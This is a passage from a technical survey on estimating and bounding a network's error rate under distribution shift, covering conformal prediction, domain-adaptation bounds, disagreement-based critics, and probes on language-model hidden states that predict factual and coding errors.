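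Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples to build sets of possible answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It relies on the same ranking argument as a threshold computed from inliers, so its guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee after a shift by giving each held-out example a weight proportional to its density ratio. The new input x gets a weight too:

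r(x) / [Σ_i r(x_i) + r(x)]

The method treats the new input's share of the total weight as if it belonged to an infinitely high score. With 99 held-out examples of ratio 1 and a new input of ratio 1, that share is 1%. If the new input's ratio is 25, its share is 20%. This exceeds the 10% of misses allowed, so the set has to include every possible answer, which is about as informative as rejecting the input.

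The guarantee requires covariate shift, a positive training density wherever new inputs can occur, and a ratio known up to a constant factor. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements, each with five input variables, from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift themselves, so they knew the true ratio. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction included the correct value 82.2% of the time on average. Using the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, and using estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%.

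*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the method needs the exact ratio or a very good approximation of it, and that this ratio may be high-dimensional. Estimating it is much easier for five numbers than for a camera image. Yet even with five inputs, one of the two estimation methods sometimes gave infinite weights, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This kept the weights finite, but it is not evidence that the true ratio was finite.

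Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of labelled examples, which a common rule of thumb estimates as (Σ r_i)² / Σ r_i². If 990 of 1,000 examples have a ratio of 1 and the other 10 have a ratio of 100, the effective number is about 39.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, but a supervisor needs a guarantee for the predictions it accepts. Suppose it accepts an input only if the conformal set contains a single class, which happens for 20% of inputs. If the sets miss the correct label for 10% of all inputs, all of those misses could be among the accepted inputs, and half of the accepted predictions would then be wrong.

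### The classic bound and its hidden term

Another approach does without the assumption of covariate shift. For problems with two classes, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in a chosen family H satisfies

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d(train, new) + λ

Here ε_train(h) is the error rate on the training distribution, measurable with labelled data. The middle term, ½d, is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on new inputs. Calculating it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and new error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

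The proof uses the classifier h* that achieves this smallest total. If h is wrong on a new input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on training inputs. The rate on training inputs is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

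With a training error of 2%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 3%, the bound is 15%. But λ includes the error of h* in the new conditions, which nobody can measure without labels from those conditions. Ben-David and colleagues describe their bound as relative to λ rather than absolute. A small λ means one classifier in the family works well in both conditions, which developers often have reason to hope for but can't confirm.

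In the two-world example, using a smaller family of classifiers H lowers the measurable term ½d but moves the uncertainty into λ, which nobody can measure. If H contains both the network and a rival that differs from it only in A, the two never disagree on training inputs but disagree on 30% of new ones, so ½d is 30% and λ is zero in both worlds. If H contains only the network, ½d is zero, but λ is 0% in the lucky world and 30% in the unlucky one.

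Calculating the bound from samples adds a further term for sampling error:

4 · √[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. With v = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.57, or 57 percentage points. Modern networks have a far higher v. Rosenfeld and Garg add that such bounds are usually too loose to be informative and often impractical to compute, because they consider every pair of classifiers. Their own bound compares only the deployed network with other classifiers, but it also needs an assumption about the unseen labels.

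### A newer benchmark

In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) improves on a more recent form of the classic bound, which replaces ½d with a discrepancy that compares h with each rival in the family. The paper introduces a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [P_new(h ≠ f) − P_train(f is wrong)]

A rival function f raises the SMAE if it was rarely wrong in training but often disagrees with the network on new inputs, because f could be right where they disagree. Computing the SMAE requires only labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs.

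Stavropoulos proves that the new error of h is at most SMAE(h) + λ. As before, h can be wrong only if it disagrees with h* or h* is wrong. By definition, the rate of disagreement on new inputs is at most SMAE(h) plus the training error of h*, and adding the new error of h* gives SMAE(h) + λ. Stavropoulos also shows that a suitable training method can reduce SMAE(h) to nearly the discrepancy between the two sets of inputs, so the bound no longer needs a separate term for training error.

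The new bound is tighter even when the new conditions are identical to the old ones. Suppose 5% of all labels are random mistakes that no classifier can predict. The best possible error rate is then 5%, and λ is 10% because it counts those mistakes twice. The earlier bound is 15%, and the new one is about 10%.

Stavropoulos keeps λ and notes that it generally can't be estimated without test labels and that no method can avoid it in the worst case. The paper's learner accepts the new conditions only if it finds a predictor with a small SMAE, and it must accept if the inputs have not changed. In the two-world example, a designer who considers only rivals that agree with the network in A would get an SMAE of zero. The deployment would then pass the test in both worlds, including the one where 30% of the predictions are wrong.

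## How well can the error rate in new conditions be estimated or bounded in practice?

A supervisor judges inputs one at a time. Someone who has collected a batch of unlabelled images in a new city may also want to know what share of the network's predictions on them is wrong. Estimating this share is easier in one respect, because mistakes about single images can cancel out. If ten predictions out of a hundred are wrong, a method that flags the wrong ten images still gets the error rate right. But collecting more unlabelled images cannot by itself reveal the correct labels, as Han and colleagues note, so every method needs an assumption that links the new conditions to the old ones.

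### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimator, average confidence, reads the top softmax value as the chance of being right:

estimated error = average of (1 − max_k p_k) over the new inputs

A network's confidence in its predictions can be used to estimate its error rate on new inputs if the network is calibrated on them, meaning for example that 90% of the predictions with 90% confidence are correct. Networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the estimated error rate tends to be too low.

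Difference of confidences estimates the error rate on new images by taking the error rate on labelled held-out images and adding the drop in average confidence between those images and the new ones. This corrects for any overconfidence already present on the held-out images. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled held-out images only to set a threshold, which is the confidence level below which the share of held-out images equals their error rate. The estimated error rate is then the share of new images below that threshold.

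Here is an invented case with ten images of each kind, sorted by confidence:

| Images | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Held-out | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 |
| New | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 |

Suppose the network misclassifies two of the held-out images, an error rate of 20%. Its average confidence on the new images is 0.76, which gives an estimated error of 24%. Its average confidence on the held-out images is 0.852, or 9.2 points higher, so difference of confidences adds 9.2 points to the 20% error rate and gives about 29%. Two held-out images fall below a confidence threshold of 0.70, which matches the number of errors, though they need not be the two misclassified images. Four new images fall below the same threshold, so the third estimate is 40%.

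The three estimates differ widely, and the confidence values don't show which is closest to the true error rate. Each would be right under a different assumption about how confidence and errors are related in the new conditions.

### Estimates from a second network

Another approach is to train a second network on the same data with different random choices, and to use the rate at which the two networks disagree as the estimated error rate. When they disagree, at least one is wrong. But they can also make the same mistake, and the disagreement rate misses those errors. Suppose each network is wrong on 20% of the new images. If they make the same mistake on 15% and each is wrong alone on another 5%, they disagree on only 10%, half the true error rate.

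If the networks never shared a mistake, they would disagree on as much as 40%. In this simple case the estimate is correct only if exactly half of each network's errors are shared. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that networks with the same design and training data can easily share more than that after a shift. The same problem of dependent failures arises when one learned component supervises another.

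### Estimates from class proportions

Zang and colleagues studied radar detectors at sea, where finding out what caused an echo is slow and expensive. Their method assumes that the proportions of the classes stay the same while the background changes.

Suppose half of a detector's training examples were targets and half were clutter, meaning echoes from the sea. In rough weather the detector gives "clutter" a probability of 0.95 for every echo. The error estimated from average confidence is then 5%, but if half of the echoes still come from targets, the true error is 50%. The radar method uses optimal transport, which matches the detector's outputs with labels in the training proportions so that the average difference between output and label is as small as possible. It has to match half of the outputs with "target", a difference of 0.95 each, and half with "clutter", a difference of 0.05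 each. The average difference is 0.50, so the method correctly estimates the error at 50%.

The researchers used 71 recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70. To keep the many easy recordings from dominating, they averaged the estimation errors within bands of true error rate and then across the bands. With two classes, estimates from average confidence were off by 32 percentage points, those from thresholded confidence by 27, and those from optimal transport by 3.8. A version of optimal transport that counts matching costs above a threshold was off by 2.2. With five classes, the estimation errors rose to 38, about 32, 9.5 and 6.2 points, in the same order.

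The method fails if the proportions change. In the example, if only 5% of the echoes in rough weather came from targets, the true error would be 5%, but the estimate would still be 50%. The method's large advantage is also not a general finding. When Rosenfeld and Garg tested an earlier version of the idea on photographs and other images, it did about as well as thresholded confidence.

Known class proportions guarantee a minimum error rate. If half of the echoes are clutter and the detector labels 80% of all echoes "clutter", at least 30% of its labels must be wrong. The proportions don't show how far the actual error rate is above that minimum, because equal numbers of targets mistaken for clutter and clutter mistaken for targets leave them unchanged.

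A related measure, the nuclear norm, needs no matching. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of softmax outputs, and it is high when the predictions are confident and spread over many classes. For two images and two classes, with the norm scaled to a maximum of 1, it is 1 if the network confidently assigns one image to each class, 0.71 if it confidently assigns both to the same class, and 0.5 if it gives the two classes equal probability for both images.

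*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such measures on ordinary and fine-grained image collections. It reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy between test sets that a linear fit to the measure explains. Thresholded confidence had an average R² of 0.891, but only 0.409 for one network on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The nuclear norm averaged 0.984 and never fell below 0.964. It became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, whereas average confidence remained reliable.

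Estimating an error rate from a measure, even one with a high R², requires first fitting the line to test sets with known accuracy. Deng and colleagues used artificially corrupted images for this. Because they tuned the estimate on these outliers, it depends on the real shift following the same line as the corruptions. On several real collections, such as sketches, results for the nuclear norm fell close to the line.

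### Each estimator assumes a cause

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the accuracy of error estimates depends on why the data changed. It tests a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. The tests simulate a fall in users' activity, a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the users, and both together. The model uses decision trees rather than a neural network, but error estimators face the same problem with either.

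The study compared two estimators, importance weighting and optimal transport, with a baseline that assumes performance has not changed. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled old examples like those common in the new data. The study's version of optimal transport pairs new records with labelled old ones and assumes that the change did not affect the correct labels. The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1.

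| Cause of the change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was accurate when its assumption about the cause was right, but worse than no estimate when that assumption was wrong. The records looked much the same under either cause, with less activity in both cases. Similarly, a camera's images might become darker because of more night driving or a sensor fault.

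### A bound from disagreement

An estimator that sometimes underestimates the error rate is of limited use in a safety case. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore aimed for an upper bound. Their method trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the network on inputs like the training data and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the critic still rarely disagrees on the new inputs, the network probably makes few errors there.

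For the network h and any other labelling g, the disagreement gap is

Δ(h, g) = (disagreement on new inputs) − (disagreement on training-like inputs)

If g is the true labelling y*, disagreement with it is simply error, so

new error = training-distribution error + Δ(h, y*)

This is exact but of no direct use, because nobody knows y* on the new inputs. The gap for the critic c, on the other hand, needs no new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is at least as large:

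Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c)

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

new error ≤ measured training-distribution error + measured Δ(h, c) + √[(n + 4m) · log(1/δ) / (2nm)]

where n is the number of training-like inputs used for measurement and m the number of new ones. The last term allows for chance in the samples.

Suppose the network's error rate on training-like images is 0.08, and the critic disagrees with it on 0.30 of the new images and 0.05 of the old ones, a difference of 0.25. With 5,000 images of each kind and a 1% chance of failure, the sampling term is 0.048, so the bound is 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.048, or about 0.38. With only 68 new images, the sampling term rises to about 0.19. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 115,000 images of each kind.

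### What the assumption amounts to

Adding the training-distribution error to both sides of the assumption gives the error in new conditions on the left and the bound, without its sampling term, on the right. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling, the assumption and the bound are equivalent. The theorem therefore replaces a direct claim about the error rate with a claim about critics, which people may find easier to judge, but it does not derive the bound from a weaker assumption.

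They defend the claim by arguing that the true labels are never the worst possible ones for a given network, whereas the critic is trained to disagree with the network as often as it can. They also cite evidence that a simple classifier on a network's existing features can often do well after a shift. If so, only the simple labellings that fit the training data need to be considered, and the critic searches among those.

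The two-world example shows when this works. Region A contains 30% of the new inputs and no training data. A critic that disagrees with the network everywhere in region A and agrees with it everywhere else has a gap of 0.30. The bound is then at least 30%, which is valid in both worlds.

But the critic is a linear classifier that receives only the network's features or logits. If dogs and trucks have the same features, a critic that gives the same label as the network for trucks must also do so for dogs. The gap is then zero no matter how many dogs the network misclassifies as trucks. So the features that prevent a supervisor from detecting a new input can also make the bound too low.

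With correct labels for the new inputs, researchers can check afterwards whether the assumption held. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for shifts with at least 500 new images, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. They could prove the assumption in 55.7% of cases when the critic used features and in 25.7% when it used logits. The other cases remain undecided. Because this check requires labels for the new inputs, it can't help when the error must be estimated without them.

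### Results on eleven datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, with shifts such as corrupted photographs, satellite pictures from later years, tissue samples from other hospitals, and drawings in place of photographs. In the table, the validity rate is the share of cases in which the predicted error was at least as high as the true error. The mean error is the average gap between the two, in percentage points. "Ordinary" networks include some that also used unlabelled new images during training. The last two columns cover networks trained to hide the difference between old and new images.

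| Method | Ordinary: validity | Ordinary: mean error | Trained to hide shift: validity | Trained to hide shift: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 | 1.7% | 10.9 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 | 18.3% | 8.1 |
| Disagreement bound, features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
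| Disagreement bound, logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Same, without sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

An estimator that overestimated the error rate as often as it underestimated it would have a validity rate of about 50%. The first four methods have much lower validity rates, so they usually underestimate the error rate. They also became more optimistic as the true error rose, when a warning mattered most. When thresholded confidence underestimated an ordinary network's error rate, it did so by 8.4 points on average.

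The disagreement bound was almost always valid for ordinary networks, but on average it was about 15 percentage points above the true error with logits and about 28 with features. A network with a true error of 5% might thus get a bound of 20% or 33%. A carmaker with a limit of 15% would have to reject that network, even though it was well within the limit. Logits give a tighter bound than features because they contain fewer numbers, which gives the critic fewer ways to disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried restricting the critic to the few directions in which the features vary most. This made the bounds tighter still, but beyond some point many of them were invalid.

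Removing the sampling term lowered validity from 98.9% to 75.6%, and the invalid results were too low by 7.2 points on average. Some of these errors were due to chance, since a few test sets had only 68 images. With very large samples, the chance errors would disappear, but so would the extra margin from the sampling term, and validity would depend almost entirely on the assumption about the critic.

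A designer could instead make an ordinary estimator safer by adding a fixed margin. Rosenfeld and Garg learned such margins from all but one of the collections and tested them on the remaining one. With a margin meant to give 95% validity, thresholded confidence reached 94.4%, with a mean error of 15.0 points, the same as the disagreement bound. Optimal transport reached the same validity with a slightly lower mean error of 14.0. The methods differed more in how far their estimates fell short when they were too low, which averaged 8.8 points for thresholded confidence, 6.5 for optimal transport and 0.1 for the disagreement bound.

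All of these figures describe the network's error across all inputs. With a supervisor, what matters is the error rate among the predictions it accepts. In principle, a designer could compute the same bound from accepted inputs alone. If the supervisor in the worked example accepted 4,500 of the old images and 2,500 of the new ones, the sampling term would rise only from 0.048 to 0.054. However, the bound's assumption might become less safe, because a supervisor accepts new inputs that resemble old ones, and it is hardest to train a critic to disagree with the network on those inputs without also disagreeing on the old ones.

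### Networks trained to hide the shift

Domain-adversarial training uses unlabelled new images to make a network's features similar under old and new conditions. It penalises the network whenever another classifier can tell from the features whether an image is old or new. Researchers hope that a rule learned on old images will then work on new ones.

A critic with a large gap could also distinguish old images from new ones well, by labeling an image new whenever the critic disagrees with the network. With equal numbers of old and new images, this rule is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. If training keeps every such rule below 55% accuracy, Δ cannot exceed 0.10. In the worked example, the bound would then be at most 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.048, or about 23%, even if the network got half of the new images wrong.

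Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to fail more often for these networks, and with logits its validity fell to 75%. A designer can anticipate this problem because it depends on a known choice of training method. Ordinary training can also make old and new features overlap, as in the example of dogs and trucks, but nobody has chosen that overlap and there may be no warning of it.

### Does training find the best critic?

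The bound also requires a successful search for the critic. Training can't maximise the number of disagreements directly, because that number changes in jumps, so it minimises a smooth loss instead. If the resulting critic has a smaller gap than the best one available, the bound looks tighter only because the search failed.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen whenever there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of image makes up 50% of the old data and 60% of the new. A critic that disagrees on exactly these images has a gap of 0.10, but the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg used is lowest for a critic that agrees on them, which has a gap of zero.

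Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for the new images, −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the class the network predicted. They present a proof that minimising this loss together with the usual loss on the old images always leads to the largest gap, but the same example contradicts it. On the images in question, the combined loss is lowest when p is about 0.45, however the critic divides the other 0.55 among the remaining classes. The critic disagrees with the network if one class gets all of it, but if nine classes share it equally, each gets about 0.06, so the critic still agrees and the gap is again zero. The proof assumes p is above one half whenever the critic agrees, which is guaranteed only with two classes.

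The new loss at least allows the right critic, which the old loss rules out in this example. It also did better in practice, finding the larger gap in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. For networks trained to hide the shift, the bound failed 6 times with the new loss and 13 times with the old one. But when the researchers set a very small allowed chance of failure, the bound failed more often than that with either loss.

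A larger gap also means a looser bound. The table shows some of Marchant and colleagues' results on unaltered test images. Each result comes from a single run, and they caution against comparing individual rows.

| Shift | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frost | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, altered contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Satellite images, later years | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
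| ImageNet in 13 broad classes, unseen sub-classes | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Product photographs to clip art | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

With the new loss, the bound was 100% in 7 of the 17 shifts they list, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 100%. In the fourth row, the bound was slightly below the true error. They also tried to defeat the bound by altering some of the new images too slightly for most people to notice. With half of the images altered in a 30-class task, the true error was 81%, but the bounds were 62% with the old loss and 71% with the new one.

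### Tightening the bound

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried to make the bound less pessimistic. Old and new data often overlap, as when some streets in the new city look just like streets at home. On such images, training pushes the critic both to agree, because they resemble old data, and to disagree, because they belong to the new batch. Mishra and Liu found that this conflict made critics disagree more than necessary. They therefore train another classifier to tell old images from new, and weight the critic's disagreement on each new image by the estimated probability that the image is new.

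For ordinary networks, with the critic on logits, this reduced the mean error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but validity fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, although the stated chance of failure was 1%. With the critic on features, the mean error fell from 28.4 to 25.4 points and validity from 100% to 98.9%. When the tighter logit bound failed, it was too low by 2.9 points on average, so it may suit someone who can tolerate small violations, but it would not support a claim of 99% confidence.

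The improvement depends on a second assumption, that errors in the overlapping region make up no larger a share of the new data than of the old. Covariate shift alone can violate this assumption. Suppose airport scenes make up 10% of the old images and 50% of the new ones, and the network misclassifies a fifth of them in both conditions. Errors on airport scenes then rise from 2% of all images to 10%, though the scenes look the same and their correct labels have not changed. The gradual discount limits the effect here, because the classifier would still give such scenes a 0.83 probability of being new. Mishra and Liu suspect that their bound fails when it overestimates the overlap, and they leave better ways of measuring the overlap to future work.

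### What a few labels are worth

All of these bounds need a batch of inputs from the new conditions, so none is available when conditions first change. Once a developer has such a batch, labelling part of it may be the better option. If someone labels 1,000 randomly chosen new images, the true error rate is at most 4.8 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. The worked example with 5,000 unlabelled images of each kind has the same sampling margin, but it also adds a disagreement gap and relies on an assumption about a critic. If 200 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, the bound would be about 25%, compared with 38% in that example.

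Labels are harder to get when nobody can determine the correct answer in time, as with a ship that passed a radar hours ago. Zang and colleagues propose using their error-rate estimates in such cases to decide when a detector needs retraining. An estimate that is a few percentage points too low can still be useful for this, as long as it rises when the detector gets worse.

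## Does the hypothesis hold for large language models?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, the pretraining corpus. The model has no fixed list of answers, and people ask it about almost anything, so it is often unclear whether a question counts as an outlier. The two sources of information in the 2019 hypothesis still have direct counterparts in the corpus and the model's internal activations, called hidden states. Both help predict factual and reasoning errors, but how well depends heavily on the kind of question and error.

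### How often the corpus mentions a fact

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J-6B to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. The model was trained on the Pile, a public corpus, so they could count how often each first number appears in it. With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of the answers right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems whose first number was in the most frequent tenth than on those whose first number was in the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. Models have since become far better at arithmetic, so the size of these gaps is mainly of historical interest. The gaps also don't establish that frequency caused the difference in accuracy, because frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply.

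*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested factual questions and counted relevant training documents instead of words. It found these documents by entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts as relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 counted documents that the researchers read contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful.

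They also tested for causation by training a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the difference between them was small. This is good evidence that the relevant documents cause the higher accuracy, at least for factual questions and a model of that size.

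A supervisor could not use this count, however, because computing it requires knowing the correct answer. Someone who doesn't know where Dante was born can count documents about Dante, but not documents about Dante and Florence. Counts of the question's subject alone also correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappeared among the questions where a warning would be most useful, those whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

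Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested counts that a supervisor could obtain. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of the open RedPajama corpus and counted how often short sequences from the question and the model's answer occur in it. On open factual questions, the question's counts distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. These counts had no measurable value when the model had to take its answer from a supplied passage. Very common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised stock phrases.

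The counts were more useful when combined with the probability the model gave its own answer. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding the counts improved a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain looks large partly because the tree did badly without the counts. A simple threshold on the answer's probability reached 64.2% on NQ-Open, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points between runs.

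These results may be weak partly because a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the question uses an unusual name. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, his pseudonym. In a preliminary test in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), changing only the name made a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, in 23.7% of pairs.

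They then counted how often each person or thing was mentioned under any name, and how often under the exact name in the question. Both counts correlated with accuracy in ten models with open corpora. After they controlled for one count, the other's correlation with accuracy was at most 0.15 over all questions, or about 2% of the remaining variation. The two counts overlap, so together they explain more than these separate figures suggest. In the largest of these models, OLMo 2 32B, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.08. Corpus frequency therefore affects accuracy, but it is a weak guide to whether any single answer is wrong.

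### When the corpus is secret or very large

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training corpora, so outside researchers have to use substitutes. Kandpal and colleagues found that five public corpora largely agreed on which facts are common and which are rare, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A fact's count in one of these corpora is therefore a reasonable guide to its relative frequency in a similar unpublished corpus. Wikipedia page views are a proxy that is easier to obtain. Neither substitute can establish that a particular fact is missing from an unpublished corpus, and neither covers private data.

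Even with an open corpus, "outside the training data" has no obvious meaning. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a question asking who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. The three tokens in "Manifesto" occur about 1.6 million times in the parts of RedPajama they searched, and "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times. The full question may not occur at all. Whether the question counts as familiar therefore depends on how long a sequence one searches for, and the corpus may also state the fact in other words. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) avoids part of this problem by counting sentences that probably express the fact, whatever their wording.

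Zero counts are particularly hard to interpret, because the software may simply have failed to recognise a name. Kandpal and colleagues discarded them, as did Nishida and colleagues, who could use 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of fact and name in their analysis of the Pile. The correlations in both studies therefore apply to facts that are more or less common in the corpus, not to facts that are absent from it. In the multiplication experiment, even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times.

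A more practical definition of changed conditions compares new questions with the data used to build the supervisor rather than with the model's whole corpus. If a developer fits an error detector on trivia and then uses it on mathematics, conditions have changed for the detector, even if the model's corpus contained plenty of both. Most studies of hidden states use this definition.

### Probes on hidden states

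To train a linear probe, a simple form of the probes described earlier for vision-language models, the designer asks the model questions with known answers, stores the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and labels each answer right or wrong. Training then finds a weight for each number in h, and a constant b, so that the following value is high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

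The language model itself does not change. One minus p(correct) can serve as an anomaly score.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it is applied to. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the probe works best on "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence. For Mistral-7b-instruct, probes on the answer's own tokens had AUROCs of 0.85 on trivia, 0.92 on sentences that test for gender bias and 0.92 on mathematics. The best scores computed from the logits had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.59 and 0.71. On data like that used for training, the hidden states contained more information about errors than the output did.

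A probe can predict an error before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's hidden states at the end of questions it went on to answer correctly, and separately at the end of those it got wrong. They used the direction from one average to the other as the probe. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83 across six models. As few as 160 examples gave solid results. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a similar probe had an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

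Such early predictions seem to get harder when the model reasons at length before answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because the outcome depends more on reasoning that has not happened yet. A small neural network used as the probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe misses.

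### How probes do on new data

The trivia probe transferred well to some other subjects. On questions about which country a city is in, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88, and it beat a classifier that used only the text of the question. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.60, and more training data did not help.

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on every pairing of ten datasets. Most did better than chance on new data, but they rarely did better than scores taken from the logits, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. The evaluation also favored the probes. If a probe ranked new answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, the researchers counted it as 0.7, and they used the best token and layer for each test dataset. A designer could do neither without labels from the new data.

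Failures also occur within a single field. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports that a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.954 on one set of artificial research questions, but 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of exam questions. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.837 on question answering in a new collection, but fell to between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

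In the newest of these tests, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge whether each of their own programs was correct, then tried to predict whether that yes-or-no verdict was right. They trained probes on algorithmic puzzles (LiveCodeBench) and tested them on practical tasks (BigCodeBench). In separate tests, they changed only the programming language. The table shows the AUROCs. "Confidence" is the probability of the verdict and needs no labelled errors.

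| Model and signal | Puzzles | Puzzles to practical tasks | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, causal probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, causal probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

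The ordinary probes did worse on a new programming language but still did better than confidence. They were useless on a new kind of task, including the probe that had scored 0.829 on puzzles. The researchers chose the layers without using the new data, so the results show what a designer could have achieved in advance.

The causal probe uses only six directions in the hidden state. To find them, the researchers copied the part of the state along those directions from the model's run on one program into its run on another, and adjusted the directions until the second run produced the first one's verdict. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, and found that features with such a causal role were the most robust predictors in several language tasks. In the programming tests, the probe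 helped Qwen3-Coder when the language changed, but directions that control a verdict don't necessarily show whether it is right, and the probe gave gpt-oss no significant advantage.

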